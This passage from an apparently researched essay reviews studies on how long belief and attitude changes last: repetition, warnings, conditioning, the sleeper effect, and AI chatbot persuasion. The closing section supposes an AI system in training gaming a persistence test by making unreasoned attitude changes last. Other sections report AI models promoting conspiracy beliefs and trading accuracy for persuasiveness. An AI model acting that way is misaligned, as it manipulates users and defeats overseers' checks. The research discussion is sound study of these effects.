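| 3 (68 students, six-point scale) | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

None of the negative figures differs reliably from zero. Early truth ratings therefore removed the effect for known facts in all three experiments, but it persisted for unknown facts. Trying to judge accuracy probably brings the right answer to people's minds, which can happen only if they already know it. Participants in the first experiment also spent longer on truth ratings than on interest ratings (5.6 seconds against 4.1), but extra reading time alone should have reduced the effect for unknown facts too.

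In a fourth experiment, 89 students judged the statements two days after first reading them, and the protection for known facts remained. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, by contrast, the benefit of early truth judgements wore off after about two days, perhaps because most experiments use obscure trivia. With such trivia, an early judgement may help only because people remember their first answer and repeat it, and they forget it within days. Someone who has noticed that a statement contradicts a fact she knows has a better basis for rejecting it again.

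Judging accuracy early also makes repetition less effective outside trivia. Calvillo and Smelter (2020) found this with news headlines in two experiments with 575 people, reported in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*. The method may still be of limited use in politics because people differ in how much they know about it, as Brashier explained in Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021).

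### Warnings before and after exposure

Warnings can help even people who do not know the facts, if the warnings come early enough. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) showed participants 36 trivia claims for five seconds each and later asked them to judge these and 36 new ones. Some participants learned before the first reading that half of the claims were false, while others learned this only before the final judgement or not at all. In the third experiment, a vaguer warning that "some" claims were false worked equally well.

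| Experiment | Time between reading and judgement | Effect with no warning (d) | Effect with a warning only before judgement (d) | Effect with a warning before first reading (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (220 students) | 3 to 6 days | 1.31 | – | 0.70 |
| 2 (282 online workers) | 20 minutes | 1.70 | 1.85 | 0.72 |
| 3 (404 online workers) | 20 minutes | – | 1.47 | 0.64 |

In the second and third experiments, people who received an early warning also received a late one. The late warning probably added little, since it made no detectable difference on its own.

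The early warning still reduced the effect of repetition several days later. In the first experiment, participants accepted about 51 per cent of new claims as true whether or not they had received a warning. They accepted 70 per cent of repeated claims without a warning and 60 per cent with one. Most studies of the illusory truth effect alert people to falsehoods during the exposure phase, either by warning them or by asking them to judge whether claims are true. Jalbert and colleagues therefore argue that the published averages understate the effect of repetition in daily life, where false claims seldom come with a warning.

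Early warnings seem to work by making people more sceptical while they read. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, confirmed that a warning lowers ratings of repeated claims and leaves ratings of new ones unchanged. They also mixed obscure claims with either blatantly true or blatantly false ones. All the obscure claims, including those participants had not seen before, seemed more credible when mixed with blatantly true ones.

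Jalbert and colleagues found that participants who received an early warning believed repeated claims less, including true ones. The warnings did not consistently help participants tell true claims from false ones.

Learning that half of some claims are false also doesn't teach people how repetition affects their judgements. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, gave participants the explanation that reflection requires by describing the truth effect, and asked them to prevent it from influencing their judgements. In the first experiment, they advised participants to consider whether each statement had already appeared, but the effect did not shrink significantly. In the second, they added reminders and questions to check that participants had understood, and the effect became smaller but did not disappear. Nadarevic and Ziegler's conference abstract, *Do warnings eliminate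 the truth effect for mock tweets*, mentions a 2020 study with the same outcome.

These experiments come closest to testing how reflection affects belief in repeated claims. People who understood the influence of repetition and tried to resist it could remove part of it. But they were judging trivia and had no reason to care whether they had been right. A person may find it harder to discount a belief that she has held for weeks and perhaps repeated to friends.

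A general explanation also leaves people to work out which of their beliefs it applies to. Higham et al. (2017) studied warnings given after people had encountered misinformation, and found them especially effective when they identified the particular questions associated with it. Outside an experiment, people who learn that repetition inflates belief can't easily recall every claim they have heard more than once. A correction that names the false claim solves this problem, but repeating the claim also makes it more familiar.

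### Paying for accuracy and thinking analytically

Brashier's team tested whether people fail to correct themselves because they do not try hard enough, by offering participants a one-dollar bonus to encourage accuracy. According to Nieman Lab, the bonus did not change the effect of repetition. In case participants had forgotten about the money, the researchers added repeated reminders in a second experiment, but the bonus still made no difference. Analytic thinkers were no more responsive to it than others. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite another study in which the effect persisted despite monetary incentives, and one in which it persisted despite advice from reliable sources.

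Being a reflective person does not seem to help much either. In the most extensive study that Calio and colleagues review, the size of the effect was unrelated to scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. They report inconsistent results for need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. One analysis found that people who enjoy thinking were more susceptible, but only when they had not been warned about false claims.

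But Calio and colleagues found that standard measures of the effect are very unreliable for individuals, and unreliable measures can hide a real relationship. In one of their experiments, 166 people took part in two sessions about a week apart, with new statements each time. How strongly repetition affected a person in one session barely predicted how strongly it affected them in the other. Some people may therefore correct for repetition consistently, even though the experiments failed to identify them. A persistence test applied to one person would have the same problem, because her ratings in a single experiment can't reliably show how susceptible she is.

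Some of the effect can also be reasonable, even for a thoughtful person. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that people who believe repeated claims more will hold more accurate beliefs when the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. For example, a careful newspaper that prints the same figure on Monday and Friday has had four days to notice an error. A reader who knows about the illusory truth effect could therefore reasonably keep some of her extra confidence in the figure, though this reason would not apply if an advertiser had paid to repeat it.

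### Trying to resist or reverse conditioning

In most conditioning experiments, participants don't know that the researchers are trying to change what they like. *How People (Fail to) Control the Influence of Affective Stimuli on Attitudes* (2024) is about people who do know and try to control the result. Participants saw logos of drinking-water brands beside pleasant or unpleasant pictures. The instructions (reproduced in the supplement *Transparent Reporting and Explanation of Deviations from the Preregistrations*) explained that people tend to like brands they meet in a pleasant context.

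In one phase, the pictures gave correct information about the brands, and participants had to form matching impressions. In another, the pictures were misleading, and participants had to form the opposite impressions, disliking brands shown with pleasant pictures and liking those shown with unpleasant ones. Some participants learned whether the pictures were correct before the pairings, and others only afterwards. Participants rated the brands in the same session and again 24 hours later.

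People partly reversed the effect, and did so more successfully when they knew in advance that the pictures were misleading. The researchers wanted to know whether people's control fell short at encoding, when they saw the pairings, or at retrieval, when they rated the brands. At encoding, a pleasant picture might improve a viewer's impression of the brand while she is trying to resist it. At retrieval, she might remember only the picture because she had stored it separately from the word "misleading".

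To estimate how much control people have, researchers compare the two phases. In a simplified version of their model, c is the chance that a rating follows the instruction, and u is the chance that a rating which doesn't follow the instruction reflects the picture's pleasantness directly. The remaining ratings are guesses, half of which agree with the picture by luck. The proportion of ratings that agree with the picture is then:

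pictures correct: c + (1 − c) × (1 + u)/2

pictures misleading: (1 − c) × (1 + u)/2

Suppose that 82 per cent of ratings agree with the picture when it is correct and 22 per cent agree when it is misleading. The difference between these invented figures gives c = 0.6, and the second equation then gives u = 0.1.

A value of u above zero can mean that the pictures influenced people against their will, but it can also arise when people remember a pleasant picture and forget that it was misleading, because they will give the same rating. The researchers concluded that such forgetting can inflate u, particularly when people learn only after the pairings that the pictures are misleading. They also found evidence that some of the influence escapes control during encoding.

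The timing of the information also changes what people remember. Those who know in advance that a pleasant picture is misleading can combine the two facts at once and store only a bad impression of the brand. In one of the experiments, they were less accurate than the others at remembering whether the pictures had been pleasant. They were also more likely to misremember pleasant, misleading pictures as unpleasant, correct ones. Because these two errors cancel out, a person who makes both still judges the brand as intended but misremembers why. People who successfully control an influence may therefore be unable to explain their attitude correctly later.

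In both experiments that the supplement covers, each with about 160 participants, people's control had clearly weakened after 24 hours, but the estimate of uncontrolled influence had not reliably fallen. If this difference continued for weeks, the unwanted part of the effect would outlast people's ability to correct it. However, a day is too short to establish that, and uncontrolled influence may have declined without being detected. The ratings themselves changed little overnight.

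Only the people who learned afterwards that the pictures were misleading had to change an impression they might already have formed. Their task resembles reflection more closely, and they were less successful. Even so, the instructions had prepared them for misleading pictures, and they knew they would have to rate the brands. Someone who has watched a brand's advertisements for years would have to remember them without this preparation.

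### Recognition and the mere exposure effect

The misattribution account of mere exposure implies that people can correct for repetition. Someone who mistakes the ease of seeing a picture for liking it should stop once she recognises the picture and realises why it is easy to see. To test this, Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992) showed people photographs and abstract figures for either half a second or five thousandths of a second, which was too brief for people to recognise them later. Repetition increased liking more for the pictures shown for the shorter time. Bornstein and D'Agostino suggested that participants had discounted the ease of seeing the pictures they recognised.

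Later results don't fit this explanation well. The effects of logos on lecture slides, and those in the experiments by Van Dessel and colleagues, were clearer among people who remembered what they had seen. Recognition may give people a reason to discount their liking, but it may also indicate that they paid enough attention for the exposure to affect them. Whether the effect is larger with or without recognition could depend on which of these matters more in a particular experiment.

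People can also recognise something without knowing why they like it. A student can recognise a logo from last month's lectures, for example, without suspecting that seeing it there has made her like it. To test reflection, experimenters would have to tell her about the mere exposure effect, name the logos it might apply to, and ask her to rate them again. Bornstein and D'Agostino's participants had to work this out for themselves, so we can't tell from their result how much of the liking would remain after a clear explanation.

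### Why correction often falls short

Correcting an attitude is hardest for people who don't know they need to. None of the Leuven students, for example, attributed a change in their opinions to the pairings. If asked to reflect on why they liked a face, they would probably have mentioned its eyes or smile.

Knowing the cause still leaves the problem of judging its size. A person who tries to correct a rating subtracts her estimate of the bias:

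corrected rating = uninfluenced rating + actual bias − estimated bias

When someone corrects her rating for earlier exposure, the remaining error is the difference between the actual and the estimated bias. To estimate the bias correctly, she would need to know how she would have rated the claim, brand or picture if she had never met it before, which she can't observe. Suppose she rates a familiar claim 4.4 but would have rated it 3.9 if it were new. If she thinks repetition added 0.2 points, her corrected rating is 4.2, and more than half of the bias remains. If she thinks it added a whole point, her corrected rating is 3.4, and she trusts the claim less than she should.

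Nadarevic and Aßfalg looked for signs that participants discounted fluency too much and found none. Participants corrected for the effect only partly or hardly at all. This fits with people underestimating how much repetition affects them, though some may also have understood the warning and made little effort to apply it.

Even an accurate explanation of what caused an attitude may come too late to change it if the person has since built up reasons for holding it. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard demonstrated this for beliefs in 1975. They asked students to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them false feedback on how well they had done. Afterwards they told the students that they had decided the feedback in advance, regardless of the answers. Students told they had done well still rated their performance and ability higher than students told they had done badly.

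The students' first impressions probably lasted because they had begun to explain their results to themselves. A student who believed she had done well might have remembered that she was good at reading her friends' moods. When the researchers withdrew the feedback, the memory remained and still seemed relevant. People who had only watched another student receive the feedback and then hear it withdrawn also kept their first impressions, so the effect does not depend on wanting to think well of oneself.

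Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller explanation, which included how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them. This generally removed the students' false beliefs about themselves, so it worked better than only telling them that the evidence was worthless. However, the false feedback had given the students an apparent reason for their beliefs, which repetition, conditioning and mere exposure do not. The experiment therefore shows that a belief can outlast the discovery of its cause, but not how often this happens with low-elaboration effects.

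If it does happen to them, the result will be hard to classify. Suppose that posters have nudged a voter towards a candidate. The voter then finds policies to admire in the candidate's manifesto, later learns about mere exposure, and still supports the candidate. She may be defending a preference that the posters created, or she may now have reasons that would have persuaded her without them. Asking whether she still supports the candidate after reflection will not show which is true, because she would say yes in both cases.

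### Reflection after several weeks

Jalbert and colleagues used the longest delay in these experiments, three to six days between first reading and judgement, but they gave the warning before the first reading. None of the experiments tested the effect of explaining the cause weeks after the attitude or belief had formed.

One can argue for opposite predictions about what such an explanation would do. After a month, most of the effect of reading a claim once has faded, so there is less to correct. A person may also care less about defending a claim she hasn't thought about since. But she is less likely to remember where she read it, which makes it harder for her to recognise that it may need correcting. If she has thought about it in the meantime, she may have found reasons to support it.

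An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people the same explanation either on the first day or a month later, with a comparison group at each point that received none. The explanation would have to identify the particular items, because with a general warning researchers couldn't tell whether people had failed to correct a belief or failed to notice which belief needed correcting. Participants would then rate the items again and say whether they still held each view and why.

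Testing this with repeated claims would take a large sample. An explanation that halved the one-month gap of 0.14 points in the longitudinal study by Henderson, Simons and Barr would move ratings by only 0.07 points. With precision like theirs (a standard error of about 0.025 points for 500 people), detecting a difference that small four times out of five would take roughly 1,000 people in each group. Conditioning would be an easier place to start, because the change in the Leuven students' liking was large and had barely faded when they returned after two months. Explaining the pairings at that visit and then asking for another rating would have tested whether the liking could last after reflection.

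## How long attitude change from arguments lasts, including arguments from AI systems

The Leuven students kept about 93 per cent of their conditioned liking after two months, while people who had read a trivia statement once kept only about a fifth of its extra believability after one month. Judging the persistence test also requires knowing what share of the change produced by arguments lasts. Petty and Cacioppo predicted that change from arguments would last longer, but the best-known experiment testing this followed people for only two days. Most of the longer follow-ups come from political scientists and, since 2024, from researchers who study conversations with AI systems.

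### The experiments behind the prediction

*Central and Peripheral Routes*, an early paper on advertising by the theory's founders, describes attitude change through the central route as only "postulated to be relatively enduring".

In *Personality and persuasion* (1992), Haugtvedt and Petty compared how well new attitudes last in people who enjoy effortful thinking (those high in need for cognition) and people who don't. In their first study, both groups formed similarly favourable attitudes after seeing an advertisement for a telephone answering machine. Two days later, the attitudes of the people who enjoy thinking had faded less. In the second study, a message about the safety of a food additive persuaded both groups about equally, but a message arguing the opposite then had less effect on the people who enjoy thinking.

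The groups' attitudes initially changed by similar amounts, which helps the comparison because a larger change might last longer simply because it is larger. But need for cognition is a personality trait, so researchers could not assign it at random. People who enjoy thinking may also have better memories or give more consistent answers in general. They may also have kept thinking about answering machines during the two days, in which case the extra persistence came from that later thinking rather than from how they first read the advertisement.

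*Persuasive Communication of Risk Information* reports a field experiment in which need for cognition was again related to attitude persistence. This extends the finding beyond the laboratory, but the experiment has the same problem of relying on a trait.

In *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, a master's thesis at Queen's University in Canada, Lindenberger (2025) tried to change how much people thought. Participants read a message on the side they already leaned towards and took a quiz about it. Some conditions included a distracting picture to reduce actual thinking, and Lindenberger gave participants feedback after the quiz to change how much they felt they had thought. Participants then read a message arguing the opposite side.

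Lindenberger's two studies tested whether actual thinking, or merely feeling that one has thought hard, makes an attitude resist change. If the feeling alone protected an attitude, resistance would not be a sign of real thought. Neither actual nor felt thinking clearly predicted resistance, and in the second study felt thinking had a marginal effect in the opposite direction to the prediction. Lindenberger suspects that the manipulations were too weak, so the result counts only a little against the theory. It does show that the link between thought and durability is not strong enough for every reasonable experiment to find it.

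### Opinion pieces, fact-checks and doorstep conversations

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports two randomised experiments with five newspaper opinion pieces, one experiment on members of elites and the other on the general public. The online part enrolled 3,567 people and assigned them to a control group or one of five treatment groups, according to Morton (2018), in *Weird Science*. The pieces shifted attitudes on the policy in question by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the shift was still detectable after a month.

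World Economic Forum (2018) reports that the gap between readers and the control group shrank by about half within ten days and then changed little up to day 30. Coppock and colleagues have since corrected ten errors in the paper, but *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* states that none of them changes a conclusion.

If the effect had kept halving every ten days, only an eighth of it would have remained after 30 days. About half remained, so part of the change seems to have faded quickly while the rest hardly faded. As with repeated trivia, the averages cannot show whether some readers kept the whole change or all of them kept part of it.

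Another reason for caution is that in nearly all the longer follow-ups, the researchers know that people read arguments, but not whether they weighed them or relied on a cue such as the author's reputation. The share of change that remains after a month therefore covers all change that followed exposure to arguments, not just change that came from weighing them.

Belief change based on accurate information can also fade. Song, Chae and Groeling (2026), in *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction*, ran two experiments with nearly 7,000 participants and found that the belief change produced by fact-checks is often temporary. Such a change would fail a persistence test despite its accurate basis.

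Doorstep conversations produced a more durable change. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested conversations of about ten minutes on prejudice against transgender people, in a randomised trial in which 56 canvassers called on 501 voters in South Florida. Prejudice fell, and the reduction lasted at least three months. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, even after the researchers had shown voters arguments against it.

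This appears to be what the elaboration likelihood model predicts. Broockman told Scientific American that the canvasser says very little and that the skill lies in getting the voter to do "mental work". Voters recalled times when they had suffered discrimination and related them to what transgender people experience. The three-month result doesn't show how this changed their attitudes. It could have given them a reason to oppose unfair treatment, because they knew how it feels, or it could have attached a strong feeling to a group of people.

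### When a message gains force over time

A message usually has its largest effect immediately, and the effect then declines. In the sleeper effect, a message gains influence over time because people stop connecting it with their reason for rejecting it.

Carl Hovland and colleagues came across this pattern during the Second World War, when they showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and measured their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks. Hovland's team thought the viewers had at first dismissed the film as propaganda and then forgotten where its message came from.

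Follow-up experiments in the early 1950s complicated this explanation. Participants read messages from trustworthy or untrustworthy sources, and when asked weeks later, they could often still name the untrustworthy one. Hovland's group concluded that people do not have to forget the source, as long as the message comes to mind without it. Researchers call the source's bad reputation a discounting cue, which is information that leads people to give a message less weight.

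The effect then proved so hard to reproduce that some psychologists proposed giving up on it. In 1978, Gruder and colleagues obtained it by meeting four conditions. The message has to be persuasive on its own, and the cue has to be strong enough to suppress it at first. Enough time must pass for the two to come apart, and the message must still have some force by then. Pratkanis and colleagues reported 17 experiments in 1988 in which the effect appeared mostly when people learned about the source after reading the message. They suggested that the message and the cue act like two opposing communications that fade at different speeds:

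net change = M × 2^(−t/m) − C × 2^(−t/c)

M is the size of the message's initial effect, C is the size of the cue's initial opposing effect, t is the time since exposure, and m and c are the half-lives of the two effects. As an invented example, suppose the message initially adds 10 points and its effect halves every eight weeks, while the cue initially subtracts 8 points and its effect halves every two weeks.

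| Weeks since exposure | Message | Cue | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | −8.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | −4.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 7.1 | −2.0 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 5.0 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

After 16 weeks, the change is still larger than it was on the first day. A test comparing the two measurements would find that more than 100 per cent of the change had persisted, although the message has lost three quarters of its persuasive force.

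An attitude can therefore last without being well founded. Suppose a shopper reads a detailed article about the safety of a sweetener, then learns that the manufacturer invented the data and rightly dismisses the article. Two months later she remembers the experiments but not the fraud. Her attitude toward the sweetener has become stronger because she has forgotten a good reason to doubt its safety, and she buys it.

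A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín found a stronger sleeper effect when people were more able or more motivated to think about the message, so careful reading does not protect against it. Thinking about the arguments helps people remember them after they have forgotten the cue that discredited the message. A carefully considered attitude can therefore last for months even though it rests on evidence the person once knew to be worthless.

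Warning labels can also lose some of their effect over time. In 2021, Grady, Ditto and Loftus attached warnings to false headlines and expected that placing the warning before the headline would prevent a sleeper effect. Belief in the headlines still rose over two weeks, but by less than when the warning appeared with the headline. The notice beneath many chatbots' answers that the system can make mistakes is also a discounting cue. A user may take it into account while reading but later remember only the answer.

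### Conspiracy beliefs after talking to a chatbot

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) report the most durable change from argument in the AI literature, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked American participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An AI system, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed each description into one statement, and the participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who rated it above the midpoint then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which took about eight minutes. The AI responded to the treatment group's own evidence and tried to talk them out of the theory, while it discussed something unrelated with the control group.

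Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Costello and colleagues surveyed the same people again after ten days and after two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, average belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points (interval about −2.2 to 2.3). About 14 per cent of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

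These figures come from the original analysis, which the authors have since corrected. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in 2026, Phelan explains that the analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The authors told the journal that the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a corrected archive with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. In the corrected results, the reduction is still about 20 per cent of initial belief and is still present two months later. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had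 reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks secure, though the exact numbers may shift a little.

A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

Facts seem to account for most of the effect. In an experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), a full dialogue lowered conspiracy belief by 13.1 points compared with a control group, and a single tailored message lowered it by 10.3. The single message gave no chance to build rapport, yet its immediate effect was only about a fifth smaller, which makes it less likely that people changed their minds because they liked the chatbot. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report from the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, also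 describes a durable reduction from fact-based dialogues.

Petty and Cacioppo's account of memory would explain why this change lasted. The AI addressed the particular evidence each believer had cited, which removed some of the support the person might later have used to rebuild the belief. But the change may also have lasted because people hear about conspiracy theories less often than about most political questions. Somebody who has given up a theory about the moon landings may go months without hearing a new argument for it.

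### Political attitudes after one month and after ten

Changes in political attitudes were much less durable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position on a political issue. One month after the first experiment, people who had talked to GPT-4o retained 36 per cent of the immediate effect in one set of conversations and 42 per cent in another.

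The longest follow-up comes from a later project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Most were not told whether they were talking to a person. In September 2026, five to ten months later, 2,782 participants gave their views again.

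| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

At the follow-up, the AI's advantage over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically reliable. The shares of the immediate effects that remained are very uncertain. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, the share could be from about 3 to 26 per cent for the AI and from zero to 26 per cent for humans. So the follow-up shows that the AI changed people's views more, but not that the change faded more slowly.

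Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's effects on attitudes to fade faster than the debaters'. The AI sent nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. Participants may have had less opportunity to examine the AI's claims and think of objections, and attitudes that get less scrutiny should fade faster. As far as one can tell, they did not fade faster here. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the intervals are wide enough to allow a real difference in either direction, and people may not have thought much harder about the debaters' messages.

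Together, the two projects suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time, as it did with the opinion pieces. If the effect on political attitudes had kept shrinking by 60 per cent every month, about 1 per cent would have remained after five months and practically nothing after ten. The comparison is rough because the projects used different models and prompts. Still, most of a conversation's effect on a political attitude seems to disappear within weeks, and a small part seems to last much longer.

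Persistence is decent evidence that an attitude really changed, though it doesn't show whether thought caused the change. Participants in persuasion experiments sometimes give the answer they believe the researchers want, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect lasting months is hard to explain that way.

In the project's last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and the AI raised considerably more than professional fundraisers did. When the same people received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

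### Two studies that found no fading

Two smaller AI projects report changes that did not fade over two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot tried to move participants' moral judgements in a set direction. An index of how far they had followed it was 0.087 straight after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later. The scores after a neutral conversation were −0.020 and 0.030, so the gap between conditions went from 0.107 to 0.128.

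The data are too limited to establish a sleeper effect, although the result looks like one. The study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers. The change may well have lasted, but its apparent growth is probably noise.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people. A reflective dialogue with an AI raised their intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's own beliefs may be wrong, by 0.187 points more than the control condition. The difference was practically the same after 14 days, but the 95 per cent interval for the change between the two measurements runs from −0.092 to 0.091, which is consistent with a loss of almost half the effect.

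The paper treats this persistence as consistent with cognitive processes that go beyond "transient activation", which is a cautious form of the inference behind the persistence test. A passing mood is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts fourteen days, but that doesn't make reasoning a likely explanation, since the Leuven students' liking for paired photographs outlasted any passing mood by weeks.

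Side by side, the follow-ups with a usable figure show how much the share retained varies:

| What people met | Delay | Share of the effect left | Accuracy of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion pieces (Coppock and colleagues) | 30 days | About half | – |
| AI dialogue on conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues, original figures) | 2 months | Nearly all | 99.2% of claims true |
| AI dialogue on politics (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36–42% | 81% of claims accurate across the project |
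| AI dialogue on politics (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5–10 months | 14% | Varied widely between models |
| Reflective AI dialogue (*General Intellectual Humility*) | 14 days | Nearly all, but possibly only half | – |

After one month, arguments about politics retain perhaps two to two and a half times as large a share of their initial effect as a single reading of a trivia statement does. Petty and Cacioppo predicted a difference in this direction. But conditioned liking for unfamiliar faces held up better over two months than changes in political attitudes did over one, and about as well as the change in conspiracy beliefs. The subject of an attitude seems to affect its persistence at least as much as its origin does. People encounter politics every week but seldom see a stranger's photograph from an experiment or hear a new case for an old conspiracy theory.

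### Whether true arguments last longer

The most accurate conversations in the table also had the most durable effect, but one comparison between such different topics is not enough to conclude that accuracy makes a change last. In the short run, accuracy makes surprisingly little difference.

In a 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by AI models. The models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims, and settings that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The inaccuracy itself may not have made the models more persuasive, since telling another model to make things up produced more false claims but no significant gain in persuasion. Models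 seem to run out of accurate facts when instructed to supply many.

The 2026 project supports the same conclusion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). So participants were responding to how many claims the persuader made, with little ability to tell which were accurate.

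In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. The truth had no consistent advantage in average belief, although arguing against the theory produced more of the very large changes. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it. Instructing the models to provide only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

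The false beliefs also had limited resistance, because later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Without a correction, people might keep a false belief for as long as Costello's earlier participants kept a true one. Testing this would mean following people who had moved towards a conspiracy theory and leaving them uncorrected for two months, which would be hard to justify ethically. The comparisons of accurate and inaccurate claims therefore cover only what people thought straight after a conversation.

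These conversations also may not count as argument in the relevant sense. In the 2026 project, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a rough sign that the case is strong. If the third explanation is right, a participant persuaded after reading 37 claims has taken the peripheral route, even though every message she read consisted of reasons.

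Petty and Cacioppo expected attitudes formed through careful thought to guide behaviour as well as to last. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Self-reported learning was correlated with attitude change (r = 0.85) but not with changes in behaviour, such as signing a petition (r = −0.16). This casts doubt on the view that information-heavy conversations produce the kind of attitudes Petty and Cacioppo described. People might accept an argument and still not care enough to sign anything, but an attitude that lasts for months without affecting behaviour has only one of the features the theory predicts.

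### Repeated conversations

In most of these experiments, people had one conversation in which the AI openly argued for a position on an issue. None of the experiments isolated the effects of repetition, pairing or familiarity in an AI system's output, such as a chatbot mentioning the same claim in passing every week or a brand's name always appearing next to a friendly reply. Estimates of how long such effects would last have to come from the older research on trivia statements and photographs.

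Even for open argument, repetition could change the picture considerably. Suppose each conversation adds a points to an attitude and a share r of the total remains when the next one begins. After n conversations the change is:

a × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = a × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

In an invented example, a person talks to an AI once a month, each conversation shifts their attitude by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the total change remains by the next conversation. The change would be 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. It would eventually level off at about 16.7 points after each conversation, falling to about 6.7 before the next. The person would look stably persuaded in every survey, although no single conversation had a large lasting effect. Real conversations would probably add less each time, because the AI would run out of new arguments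 and the person's attitude would have less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

*Talk2AI* (2026) comes closest to supplying data. Its participants talked to one of four AI models about the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. The dataset contains more than 30,000 conversational turns and measures of persuasion after each session. Researchers can use it to see whether attitude change builds up from week to week, but they cannot easily separate the effects of repetition from those of argument, because by the fourth week a participant has discussed the topic four times, grown used to the chatbot and probably heard something new.

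## Can persistence separate reasoned change from exploited shortcuts?

Weekly conversations with a chatbot mix argument with repetition, and the persistence test is meant to separate their effects by checking later which opinions have lasted. Doctors face a similar problem when they use a blood marker to look for a disease they cannot observe directly, and the arithmetic they use to judge the marker also works for persistence.

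### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Treat "the change lasted" as a positive result, and "the change was reasoned" as the condition the test should detect. The hit rate is the share of reasoned changes that last. The false-alarm rate is the share of unreasoned changes that last. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio that multiplied the odds in the earlier version of Bayes' rule. Written with the base rate, or the share of all changes that are reasoned, the rule becomes:

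probability that a lasting change was reasoned = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

In an invented example, 20 per cent of all changes are reasoned, and 70 per cent of those last, compared with 30 per cent of unreasoned changes. An optimiser, such as an AI system in training, then finds ways to make 60 per cent of the unreasoned changes last.

| Out of 1,000 changes | Reasoned changes that last (of 200) | Unreasoned changes that last (of 800) | Probability that a lasting change was reasoned |
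|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 140 | 240 | 0.37 |
| After optimisation | 140 | 480 | 0.23 |

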